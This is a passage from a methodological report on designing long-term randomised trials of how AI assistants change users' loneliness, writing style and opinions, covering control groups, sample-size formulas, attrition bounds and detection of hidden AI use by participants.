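Half of the 12,365 French adults in one randomised trial were asked to have personal conversations with an AI for 28 days (Fortune, 2026). *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that this group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Participants could use any AI tool they liked, which makes the trial closer to ordinary life than the other trials in this section.

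Because the trial was large and randomised, it is good evidence that the request did some harm. It is less clear that AI was responsible. Participants were asked to talk to an AI about their feelings, goals and worries every day, while the control group carried on as usual. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers suggested that such conversations might encourage people to dwell on their problems. Writing about the same worries in a notebook might have done that too. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of how often they had talked to an AI, so dividing the harm by the increase in use would give an unreliable estimate of the harm per unit of use.

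Other trials have given the control group an activity. In a 21-day trial, one group chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day and the other played word games for the same time. Chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. But with only 183 participants, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, around seven times the size the French researchers planned to detect. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater influence on their relationships, but the trial did not randomise this perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

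In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 new university students interacted with either a chatbot or another student for two weeks, and a third group kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Comparing a chatbot with a human partner is useful for deciding which to offer lonely students, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

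The same choice of control group arises in studies of writing. If one group writes with an assistant for 20 minutes a day and the control group does nothing, the first group's unaided writing may change because they write more. If the control group instead writes alone for 20 minutes a day, both groups get the same amount of practice, so the comparison isolates the assistant's effect. Researchers who want to know the total effect of giving people an assistant should give the control group no writing task, because having an assistant may itself lead people to write more.

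### Taking the assistant away

When most people already use an assistant, it can be easier to take it away at random than to find people who have never had one. The trial mentioned earlier did this by having ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. It estimated the effect of two more weeks of access on existing users.

A withdrawal trial can detect effects that depend on continued use of an assistant, but it will miss changes that last after use stops. Suppose that a year with an assistant has permanently made users' unaided sentences two words longer. If researchers randomly block half of these users from the assistant for two weeks, sentence length won't change in either group. The difference between the groups will be zero, as it would be if the assistant had never affected anyone.

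The Mexican trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning both access and withdrawal. After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose half of the women with the app to keep full access for three more months, while the other half kept only its mood diary. At six months, these two groups had equally good mental health, and women who had been offered the app still scored 0.25 standard deviations better than those who had not. These results suggest that the benefit no longer depended on the app. A withdrawal trial alone would have found no difference, and the researchers might have concluded that the app did nothing.

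However, this was a mild test. The share of women using the app each week had already fallen from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth, and extended access added only 68 minutes of use over three months, or about five minutes a week. The effects of losing such a rarely used app may be very different from those of losing an assistant that people write with every day.

### Giving everyone the same condition

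If researchers measure participants who are still using different assistants, the results can mix the assistant's immediate effect with the effects of past use. Google had this problem with search advertising. When it shows more ads, people may click more at first and then learn to ignore them, an effect its researchers call ads blindness.

In week $t$, the difference between a group that sees more ads and a group that sees the usual number is

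$$D_t = P_t + L_t$$

where $P_t$ is the immediate effect of showing more ads and $L_t$ is the effect of what people have learned. Suppose the first group clicks 10% more in week 1 and 8% more in week 12. They may have learned to ignore ads, or the extra ads may have been less tempting in week 12 because of the season. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and that even small changes in it can hide what people have learned. They found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

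To measure what people learn from seeing ads, researchers can show two groups different numbers of ads for a few months, then show both groups the same number during a "post-period". Because both groups now see the same number of ads, any remaining difference in their behaviour comes from what they learned earlier. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks 2% less, its members have learned to ignore ads from seeing the extra ones. Researchers also show both groups the same ads during a "pre-period", before the numbers differ, to check that the groups were alike to begin with.

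A post-period measures learning only at the end of a study, so Hohnhold and colleagues also tracked it along the way. Each day they drew a new random sample of users, showed them the changed version for that day only, and compared them with users who had had it from the start. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so the difference between them comes from their earlier exposure. Akbulut and colleagues' trial lacked this comparison.

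For ten changes to the advertising system, the learned effect approached a new level along a curve close to

$$L_t = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

where $L_\infty$ is the final effect and $k$ is the speed of learning. On such a curve, if half of the change takes four weeks, three-quarters takes eight weeks and seven-eighths takes twelve. Nobody knows whether changes in writing or belief follow a similar curve, but a study with a newly drawn group each month could find out.

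Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, partly because of these experiments. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. They see this as a sign that the method measures real learning, since a user-tracking error would be unlikely to vary with ad quality.

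The same method can be used to study assistants. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use assistant X, assistant Y or no assistant for 12 weeks. In week 13, everyone writes first without an assistant and then with Y. The invented figures below are the numbers of AI-favoured words per 1,000 words.

| | Had X | Had Y | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 12, each group as assigned | 15 | 9 | 4 |
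| Week 13, everyone unaided | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Week 13, everyone with Y | 11 | 9 | 8 |

In week 12, texts written with X contain 11 more of these words than texts by people without an assistant, but most of the difference is wording that comes from X itself. When people write unaided, 2 extra words carry over from X and 1 from Y. When everyone writes with Y, people who previously had X produce more of these words than people who had Y. They may have learned to accept more of an assistant's suggestions, which an unaided task alone would not reveal.

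The unaided task should come first, so that a session with Y cannot influence it. Researchers also should not leave everyone on Y for weeks before measuring, because its influence will start to make the groups alike. They should repeat the unaided task a few weeks later to see whether the carryover fades. A second measurement also helps because people who have just lost a familiar tool may write badly for a day or two while they are annoyed or out of practice.

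The hardest part is making sure that conditions are the same for everyone after the assigned period ends. When the loneliness trial with students ended, those who had texted another student were the most likely to keep up the routine and those who had kept a journal were the least likely, according to UBC News. If participants assigned to use an assistant keep using it at home, a difference a month later may reflect current use rather than a lasting effect of the trial. Researchers therefore need to keep recording how much everyone uses assistants after the trial.

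A company that runs an assistant could run such studies on a much larger scale and for much longer. Facebook keeps a random group of users out of its experiments to measure the experiments' combined effect, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used that group as a nine-year experiment on advertising. A company that did the same with an assistant would still have to ask its users to do a task without it.

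### Unaided writing and political views

None of these chatbot trials reports how people's unaided writing style or political views changed over time. Kirk and colleagues came closest on politics, asking participants who discussed UK policy to rate their support for the issue from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The AI argued in favour each time. But their paper reports results on liking, attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI, and they plan to report a separate set of persuasion tasks in another paper.

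Even a full analysis of those ratings would measure persuasion better than drift, because participants chose from 25 topics and might rate an issue on only one day. The researchers could have measured drift by asking everyone about all 25 issues at the start and end of the month, with the issues each person never discussed as a comparison.

The other trials mostly measured loneliness, mental health, social life and attitudes to chatbots, rather than users' beliefs or writing. The experiments by Liu and colleagues on ideas people produce without AI help, and by Velez and colleagues on a single policy, fill only a little of this gap.

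Existing trials may still hold useful data on style. Participants typed thousands of messages to the chatbots, and researchers could check whether the wording of these messages became more like the chatbot's over the weeks. This would be weaker evidence than an unaided writing task, because people often write differently to a chatbot than to a colleague, but it would require no new participants.

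The table matches each design to the claim it can support.

| What the researchers assign | Claim the design supports | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or none | Having the assistant changed people by this much in total | Which feature caused the change, and whether it lasts without the assistant | Angelucci and colleagues, first six months |
| Encouragement | Asking people to use an assistant had this effect | The effect on people who would have used one anyway | Fréget and colleagues |
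| The assistant's behaviour | One version changed people more than another | Whether either version changed people compared with no assistant | Kirk and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues |
| Amount of exposure | More use had a larger or smaller effect than less | The effect of amounts outside the range tested | Angelucci and colleagues, three or six months of access |
| Withdrawal from current users | Continued access has this effect on people who already have it | Any change that lasts after use stops | The two-week break from AI assistants |
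| Different exposures, then the same condition for everyone | Past use left this much change in the person | How long the change lasts, unless researchers measure again | Hohnhold and colleagues |

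## How many people and how many weeks a study needs

A study will usually miss slow drift if it has too few people, and it may end before much drift has occurred if it runs for too few weeks. To avoid both problems, researchers planning a study set a target for its power, which is the probability that it will detect a true effect of a given size. The target is usually 80%, with a 5% significance threshold. The smallest effect a study can detect with that power is its minimum detectable effect.

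For two equal groups, the number of people who must finish the study is

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{15.7\,(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the true effect in standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between people's first and last measurements. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)². An estimate must be 1.960 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.842 beyond that for 80% of studies to find it.

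| True effect, $d$ | No baseline measurement | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 131 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 294 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Adjusting for a baseline measurement that correlates with the final one at $r$ = 0.7 roughly halves the number needed, because it removes much of the stable difference between people.

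A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, which reduces the required sample by only a quarter, and the correlation fell by about 0.003 for each extra month between measurements. These correlations came from health questionnaires, so researchers studying writing or political opinion should estimate $r$ from their own pilot.

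The saving also depends on the analysis. If researchers subtract the first score from the last, the factor $1-r^2$ becomes $2-2r$. At $r$ = 0.5 that equals 1, so the baseline saves nothing, and at lower correlations subtraction requires more people than ignoring the baseline. Using the first score as a predictor of the last avoids this. If all measurements correlate at 0.7 with one another, averaging two baseline measurements instead of using one reduces the number of people needed to detect $d$ = 0.1 from 800 to about 665.

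### A fall in spread

Homogenization is harder to detect than a shift in the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' variances has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. The same reasoning as before then gives

$$n \text{ per group} = \left(\frac{5.6}{\ln(\text{variance ratio})}\right)^2$$

| Fall in variance | Fall in standard deviation | People per group |
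|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 66 |
| 21% | 11% | 565 |
| 10% | 5% | 2,800 |

The first two rows are the ends of the range Sourati and colleagues found when models rewrote human texts. Unaided writing will probably converge less than those rewritten texts did, so the last row may be the most realistic.

Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, suggest calling a variance ratio of about 1.2 small, 2.0 medium and 2.6 large, by analogy with the usual labels for $d$ (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). By those labels, detecting a medium effect takes about as many people for spread (66) as for an average (63). Detecting a small effect takes about 940 people for spread and 393 for an average.

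Baseline scores help less here, too. With $r$ = 0.7, adjusting for each group's initial variance reduces the required sample by about a quarter, compared with half when estimating an average. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* likewise found in simulations that adding a covariate barely raised the power of tests for effects that differ between people, though the covariate was only moderately related to the outcome.

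Noise further increases the number of people a study needs. If a fifth of the variance in scores is noise, a 21% fall in the true variance appears as a fall of only 17%, and the study needs about 930 people instead of 565.

The formula also depends on the data following a bell curve. Counts of AI-favoured words are likely to be skewed, with many people near zero and a few far above. *Variance heterogeneity analysis for detection of potentially interacting genetic loci* reports that skewed or heavy-tailed data produce too many false positives in Bartlett's test, a standard comparison of variances, and that Levene's test does better. Heavy tails also make the variance harder to estimate. If the data follow a double exponential distribution, a common heavy-tailed shape, a study needs 2.5 times as many people as the table shows.

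Detecting a difference of 0.03 in average similarity between texts takes about 177 people per group if everyone answers the same prompt. This estimate uses the earlier model of pairs, with the same standard deviations as in that example (0.05 for people and 0.10 for pairs). Rotating three prompts raises the number only to about 183 per group.

### Trading people for weeks

Suppose an assistant shifts people's unaided writing by 0.01 standard deviations a week. The effect is 0.03 standard deviations after three weeks and about 0.5 after a year. The table compares this steady drift with an effect that levels off early, moving half of the remaining distance to 0.2 each week. Both columns of sample sizes assume $r$ = 0.7.

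| Length of study | Steady drift | People per group | Early levelling off | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.03 | 8,900 | 0.175 | 260 |
| 12 weeks | 0.12 | 560 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 26 weeks | 0.26 | 120 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 52 weeks | 0.52 | 30 | 0.20 | 200 |

If drift is steady, doubling a study's length cuts the number of people it needs to a quarter. The year-long study also takes less participant time in total, at 1,560 person-weeks per group instead of 26,700.

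If the effect levels off early, waiting from week 12 to week 52 gains nothing and may require recruiting more people. A study that loses 17% of its participants over the year would have to start with 241 people per group to finish with 200. Lösener and Moerbeek (2025), in *Bayesian sample size determination for longitudinal intervention studies*, describe rapid early change that later slows as typical of psychological interventions. The early shift in advice-seeking in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is an example.

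Researchers rarely know in advance which of the two shapes the change will take, so it is safer to plan for the one that requires more people. For a year-long study, that means 200 people rather than 30. Researchers should also take a measurement in the first few weeks so they can tell the two shapes apart afterwards.

### How many measurements to take

More measurements per person make each person's estimated slope more precise, but the timing of the measurements matters more than their number. If the noise in each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of one person's estimated slope is $\sigma^2/S$, where $S$ is again the sum of the measurement times' squared distances from their average. A measurement in the exact middle adds nothing to $S$, while doubling the length of the study multiplies $S$ by four.

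True slopes also differ between people, with a standard deviation $\tau$ that no amount of measurement can reduce. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two groups' average slopes, a study needs

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{15.7\,(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/S)}{\delta^2}$$

The table applies this to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations a year, with $\tau$ = 0.3 and a measure with a reliability of 0.8, so $\sigma^2$ = 0.2.

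| Measurements | Number | $S$ | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of one year | 2 | 0.50 | 192 |
| Start, middle and end of one year | 3 | 0.50 | 192 |
| Every three months for one year | 5 | 0.63 | 161 |
| Two at the start and two at the end of one year | 4 | 1.00 | 114 |
| Every month for one year | 13 | 1.26 | 97 |
| Start and end of two years | 2 | 2.00 | 75 |

A study that measures people twice over two years needs fewer people than one that measures them 13 times over one year. A study of any length needs at least about 35 people, because the variation in people's true rates of change alone requires that many.

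*Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) also shows that, for steady change, the best plan is to take half the measurements at the start and half at the end. In a study of drift, the measurements in each half could be taken in separate sessions a few days apart, so that one bad day does not affect them all.

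*Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* (Nash, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) includes a worked example that we can use to check the formula above. The example uses simulated patients to plan a trial of a treatment to slow cognitive decline. A two-year trial needed 356 people per group with yearly visits and 310 with visits every six months. The formula gives 361 and 309. A five-year trial with only one more visit than the yearly plan needed 164 people per group, even with 10% of patients assumed to miss the last visit.

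In Lösener and Moerbeek's simulations, which used 100 people and a Bayesian test, lengthening the study also raised power more than measuring more often. With one measurement per unit of time, power was 14% in a study three units long and 56% in one six units long. Measuring six times as often in the shorter study raised its power only to 32%, although this took 19 measurements per person, compared with 7 in the longer study.

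In real data, longer follow-up reduces the number of people a study needs, but by less than it would if noise were the only obstacle. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* estimates that a study with two years of follow-up needs about 2.7 times as many people as one with four years, and 4 times as many as one with six. With noise alone, the ratios would be 4 and 9.

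All this assumes steady change, and widely spaced measurements can miss change that speeds up, slows down or reverses. A measurement in the middle makes that less likely and also provides some information about people who leave before the end. For most studies of drift, two sessions at the start, one or two in the middle and two at the end would be a sensible compromise. *LIFESPAN*, a standalone design tool, lets researchers compare trade-offs between the number of measurements, their reliability and the length of a study.

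### Lost participants and diluted exposure

The simplest way to allow for attrition is to divide the required sample size by the share of people expected to finish. If a study needs 800 people per group at the end and 80% are expected to finish, it should recruit 1,000 per group. Fréget and colleagues planned this way, recruiting 10,000 people to finish with 8,000.

That allowance is too cautious when the analysis uses every measurement. Nash and colleagues instead calculate the sample that each pattern of attendance would need if everyone followed it, then combine the reciprocals:

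$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{p_1}{n_1} + \frac{p_2}{n_2} + \dots$$

where $p_1$ is the share of people with the first pattern and $n_1$ is the sample that pattern would need. In the study with five measurements in a year, people who finish need a sample of 161. People who leave after six months provide much less information about slopes, and a study made up entirely of them would need 663. If 20% leave at that point, the answer is 190 per group, compared with 161 / 0.8 = 201. Neither method corrects for any bias if the people who leave were changing differently from the rest.

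A study needs more people when some of those assigned to an assistant hardly use it and some of the control group use one anyway, because the two groups then differ less than the researchers intended. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other use an assistant, the contrast is 50 percentage points, half of what it would be with perfect compliance. The difference in outcomes is then also half as large, and the study needs four times as many people. In general, the required sample is the sample needed with full compliance divided by the square of the contrast, expressed as a fraction. The encouragement design described earlier, which raised use from 50% to 70%, would need 25 times as many people as a trial with full compliance.

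These corrections multiply. Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.1 from regular use, and expect $r$ = 0.5, a contrast of 70 percentage points and 20% attrition. They start with 1,180 people per group. Dividing by 0.7² for the contrast raises this to about 2,400, and dividing by 0.8 for attrition raises it to 3,000. If they test one outcome for style and one for belief, each at a 2.5% threshold to limit false positives, the number rises by a fifth, to about 3,600.

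### The smallest effect worth finding

Akbulut and colleagues set their smallest effect of interest at $d$ = 0.30. The basic formula gives 174 people per group for that effect, but they aimed for 380 because they wanted at least 90% power and a stricter significance threshold to allow for testing many outcomes. They finished with an average of 331 per group, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.22 for an outcome measured once and tested at the usual 5% threshold.

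If the four groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial were equal, each had 341 people and the minimum detectable effect was 0.21. The effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction, 0.19 and 0.20, are slightly below this. With groups of that size, a simple comparison is significant only if the estimated effect is at least 0.15, so a true effect of 0.1 would reach significance only if the study overestimated it by at least half. Fréget and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people per group and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.06, which matches the formula without a baseline.

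Small effects can matter when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that half of 300 million users support some policy. If the strength of support across all users follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations raises the share in favour from 50% to 52%, which is 6 million more people. Howes and Chapman cite a similar estimate that a rise of only 0.14 in adolescents' depression symptoms after the COVID-19 pandemic may have meant as many as 160,000 extra cases.

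The number of people affected cannot set the target effect size alone, because multiplying by 300 million makes almost any effect look important. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations would still change the minds of over a million people, but detecting it would take about 80,000 people per group, even with $r$ = 0.7, and small biases would be as large as the effect. For example, if 10% of one group leave and they would have scored 0.1 standard deviations below the group's average, their departure alone raises that average by 0.011 standard deviations.

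The size of drift a study needs to detect should depend on the decision the study will inform. Researchers can ask the company or regulator how much drift would lead it to change the assistant, then compare that amount with how much people change in a year anyway. The threshold should probably be lower for a shift in political opinion than for a change in sentence length, and lower for any change that is hard to reverse.

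For a year-long study of opinions, a reasonable target is to detect a shift of 0.1, or preferably 0.05 if the budget allows. Planning for 0.2 would be too optimistic. Deliberately biased autocomplete shifted opinions by about that much in a single session, but eight weeks of hidden persuasion by Velez and colleagues' chatbot shifted them by only 0.034. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to shift opinions on any one issue much more than that chatbot did.

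### Reporting that nothing changed

"No significant difference" can mean that an effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. The confidence interval distinguishes the two, and readers can often calculate it when a paper doesn't report it.

After their last session, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial had to find new uses for a household object, and the AI made some impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted an average of 0.12 more of these than the control group. The standard error was 0.20, which gives a 95% interval of −0.27 to +0.51 suggestions, or roughly −0.1 to +0.2 standard deviations. The trial therefore rules out an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the size it was designed to detect, but not one of 0.15.

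Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of flattery on how well people felt other humans understood them ($d$ = −0.08, p = 0.295). That p-value corresponds to 1.05 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.076 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.07. This is weak evidence that flattery has no effect on such feelings, because the interval includes a decrease larger in size than the effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction that the same trial found significant.

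A study whose main aim is to show that drift is small needs more people than one that aims to detect drift. For an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will fall within ±0.1 when the true effect is zero, the 15.7 in the formula becomes 21.0. With $r$ = 0.7, this raises the number of people needed per group from 800 to about 1,070.

Null results on homogenization need particular care, because a study large enough to detect a shift of 0.2 in the average could still miss a 24% fall in variance. With 200 people per group and identical variances, the 95% confidence interval for the variance ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.32.

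Some researchers prefer a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike a p-value, it can favour the hypothesis of no effect. But it is harder to check than an interval, because it depends on what the researchers assume beforehand about the likely size of the effect. In one of Lösener and Moerbeek's examples, changing that assumption moved the factor from 1.52, slightly in favour of no effect, to 0.87, slightly against it.

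A null result also applies only to the length of time studied. Kirk and colleagues could rule out effects on emotional health larger than 0.05 after four weeks. But an effect that grew steadily to 0.05 in four weeks would reach 0.65 after a year if it continued at the same rate.

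## What goes wrong in long studies and how to notice

A study with enough people and enough weeks can still give the wrong answer. Participants leave, use other assistants or get help with the task they are meant to do alone, and the assistant may change. Researchers can detect most of these problems in the data, but only if they have kept the right records from the start.

### People who leave

Attrition does the most harm when the groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose people who dislike an assistant's prose quit the group that has to use it. Those who remain will write more like the assistant, on average, even if it hasn't changed anyone's writing.

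The simplest check is to compare dropout rates between groups. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, about a tenth of participants dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.22). In the second experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 7.9% left the control group, 10.3% left after a general warning about AI, and 11.6% left after a specific one. The last rate was a possible concern (p = 0.064), so the researchers repeated their pooled analysis without that group and got nearly the same result.

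It also helps to know when people left. Of the 91 people who dropped out of the experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 74 left before rating any claims, mostly while reading the instructions. At that stage, two of the five groups lost 25 and 17 people, while the others lost 10 or 11 each. Nearly all the dropouts withdrew through the recruitment site Prolific, which then hides their demographic details, so the researchers could not tell how they differed from the rest. Researchers running a long study can avoid this by collecting baseline measurements before they assign anyone to a group.

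Paying people to finish probably helps. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for one session or $50 for both, and 97.2% came back a week later. The online writing study in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) offered a chance to win one of 20 prizes of over £30, and only 159 of about 297 people returned for the follow-up.

If one group has still lost more people, researchers can calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the loss. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed the usual method. Suppose 12 people start in each group, and these are the final counts of AI-favoured words per 1,000 words of unaided text:

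| | Scores of those who finished | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Control (10 of 12) | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 4.5 |
| Assistant (8 of 12) | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.0 |

The plain difference is 1.5 words. Lee's method then works like this:

1. Calculate the share of each group that finished, which is 83% for the control group and 67% for the assistant group.
2. Divide the difference by the larger share: (83 − 67) / 83 = 20%. About a fifth of the control group's finishers would have left if they had been given the assistant, but nobody knows which ones.
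3. Assume they are the two highest scorers, 6 and 7. Without them the control average is 4.0, and the effect is 2.0 words.
4. Assume they are the two lowest scorers, 2 and 3. The control average is now 5.0, and the effect is 1.0 word.

The effect is therefore between 1 and 2 words, ignoring sampling error, among people who would have finished the study in either group. This assumes that the assistant may cause some people to leave the study but never causes anyone to stay who would have left the control group. If some people stay only because they enjoy the assistant, the true effect can lie outside these bounds.

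The width of the bounds depends mainly on the difference between the groups' losses, not on the total. Lee studied how a US job training programme affected wages, which exist only for people with jobs. Ninety weeks after assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the programme's effect were 4.2% and 4.3%, because almost the same share of each group was working. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, had to trim 29.3% of the control group for one task. The estimated effect was +0.77 points, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so even its direction is uncertain.

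Bounds also leave out random error. The misinformation experiment had an estimate of +0.23 with bounds of +0.05 and +0.43, which seem to rule out zero. Allowing for random error widened the range to −0.28 to +0.76, which includes zero.

Researchers can also give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), when they followed up people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Weighting corrects only for differences the researchers recorded.

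Neither method, as described here, deals with homogenization. The group may have become more alike simply because its unusual members dropped out, so researchers should recalculate January's variance using only the people who finished.

### Outside use and spillover

People in the control group can also use an assistant, and over a year more of them probably will, which can make a steady effect look as if it is fading. Suppose regular use quickly adds two AI-favoured words per 1,000, and the effect then stays level. In month 2, the share of regular users is 80 percentage points higher in the assistant group than in the control group, so the groups differ by 1.6 words per 1,000. By month 12, the gap in use has shrunk to 40 points, and the difference to 0.8 words per 1,000.

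To notice whether outside use of AI is affecting the results, researchers need to record everyone's use throughout the study, including the control group's. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether outside use could explain their results by adjusting for how often people used AI, and no difference between groups gained or lost significance at the 5% level. But they measured how often each person used AI from that person's earliest answer, so the adjustment accounts for habits before the trial better than for use during it.

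People are also poor judges of how they use AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 17% of the students with access said they had used AI to draft text, while the logs showed that 29% had. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 52 people and sorted their personal questions into eight kinds, such as asking for a decision or for a list of options. Only 12 people correctly named the kind they asked most often.

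Logs are more accurate but often incomplete. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.5% of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories used another AI service more than once a month. The best record combines logs from the main assistant with a short weekly question about which other assistants people used, on how many days and for what.

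Spillover between people is harder to see. If Ines's reports sound more like an assistant each month, a colleague in the control group may start to copy her. Comparing the two then understates the assistant's effect on the office. A trial that assigns individuals to groups can't detect this, because nobody in it is free of the influence.

The solution is to assign whole offices or classes, and to vary how many people in each get the assistant. Suppose the unaided texts contain these numbers of AI-favoured words per 1,000:

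- In offices where nobody has the assistant, people use 4.
- In offices where half the staff have it, those without it use 5 and those with it use 7.

Comparing the assistant's users with their colleagues in the mixed offices gives an effect of 2 words, but comparing them with people in the untouched offices gives 3, because the colleagues have also changed by 1 word. Assigning whole offices requires more people, because colleagues tend to write alike. With 20 people per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. This design still misses what everyone picks up from AI-written news, emails and websites, since those reach the untouched offices too.

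### When the assistant changes

The AI models participants use can change during a year-long study, and a new version can be a different treatment. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that every major provider released new models between the end of the study's data collection and the end of its analysis. When Cheng and colleagues asked several models the same personal questions, GPT-5.5 was the most likely to give the user a judgement or decision outright, so people who moved to it from another model might start to rely on it differently.

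When the assistant's version changes, the scores of everyone who uses it should jump or start to trend differently on the same date, while the control group's should not. To catch changes that a company doesn't announce, researchers can send the assistant the same 100 prompts every week and score the replies with the measures they use for participants' texts.

The surest way to avoid the problem is to freeze the model, along with its hidden instructions and memory settings. Kirk and colleagues could do this because they ran Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights are public, on their own system. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it at any time. The drawback of freezing is that by the end of a long study, the results describe an old model.

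If the version does change, researchers need a new list of AI-favoured words for each one. In this invented example, users switch to version 2 in July:

| Words per 1,000 in users' unaided texts | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by version 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Favoured by version 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the researchers used only the first list, they would conclude that the drift had begun to reverse. The second list shows that people had started using the new version's vocabulary. To make this comparison, the researchers must go back and score the January texts with both lists.

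A word can also go out of fashion while the model stays the same, as "delve" did once people saw it as a sign of AI writing. If everyone avoids the word equally, subtracting the control group's change removes the problem. But regular users may avoid it more, to hide that they use AI. Researchers should repeat the analysis without the words best known as signs of AI writing and see whether the result holds.

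### Unaided tasks that people do with help

Participants who secretly use AI for the unaided writing task can create a false appearance of carryover. Suppose unaided writing contains 4 AI-favoured words per 1,000 and AI-written text contains 20. If 10% of the assistant group and 5% of the control group use AI for the task, the averages are 5.6 and 4.8. The difference of 0.8 words looks like drift, although nobody's own writing has changed. A sign of this problem is that the difference comes from a few very high scores while the median stays the same in both groups.

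Heavy ChatGPT users are more likely to get AI help with the studies they take part in. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people, who all used it at least weekly, to the 712,930 submissions they had made to more than 127,000 studies on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. A one-standard-deviation increase in a person's daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of AI help on a given submission.

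Only 1.0% of submissions involved help, though 68% of these people had used it at least once. This is the best estimate so far because it comes from records of what people did. However, it leaves out other AI services and averages over all kinds of tasks, including many with no writing.

Studies with open questions find more. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted answers they probably had not typed themselves. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% on Prolific that summer, but 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site. Their two groups had about 50 people each, but the gap is far too large to be chance. For a 250-word essay on a good platform, it is more sensible to expect several percent than 1%.

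Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves seem to be a smaller problem for now. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, in which fewer than 1% probably came from programs rather than people. Prolific paid for the test and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool, so they can't confirm the figure.

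Xu and Malkin also compared ways of catching help:

- **Copying and pasting** was the most useful sign. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question.
- **Asking people** worked on Mechanical Turk, where 38.8% admitted to using AI. On Prolific nobody did.
- **Switching tabs** was unreliable alone, because people do it for many reasons.
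- **Speed and mouse clicks** did not separate the groups. The suspected AI users actually took longer, though not significantly so.

Blocking paste altogether can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% had no keystroke data, perhaps because people had disabled the recording.

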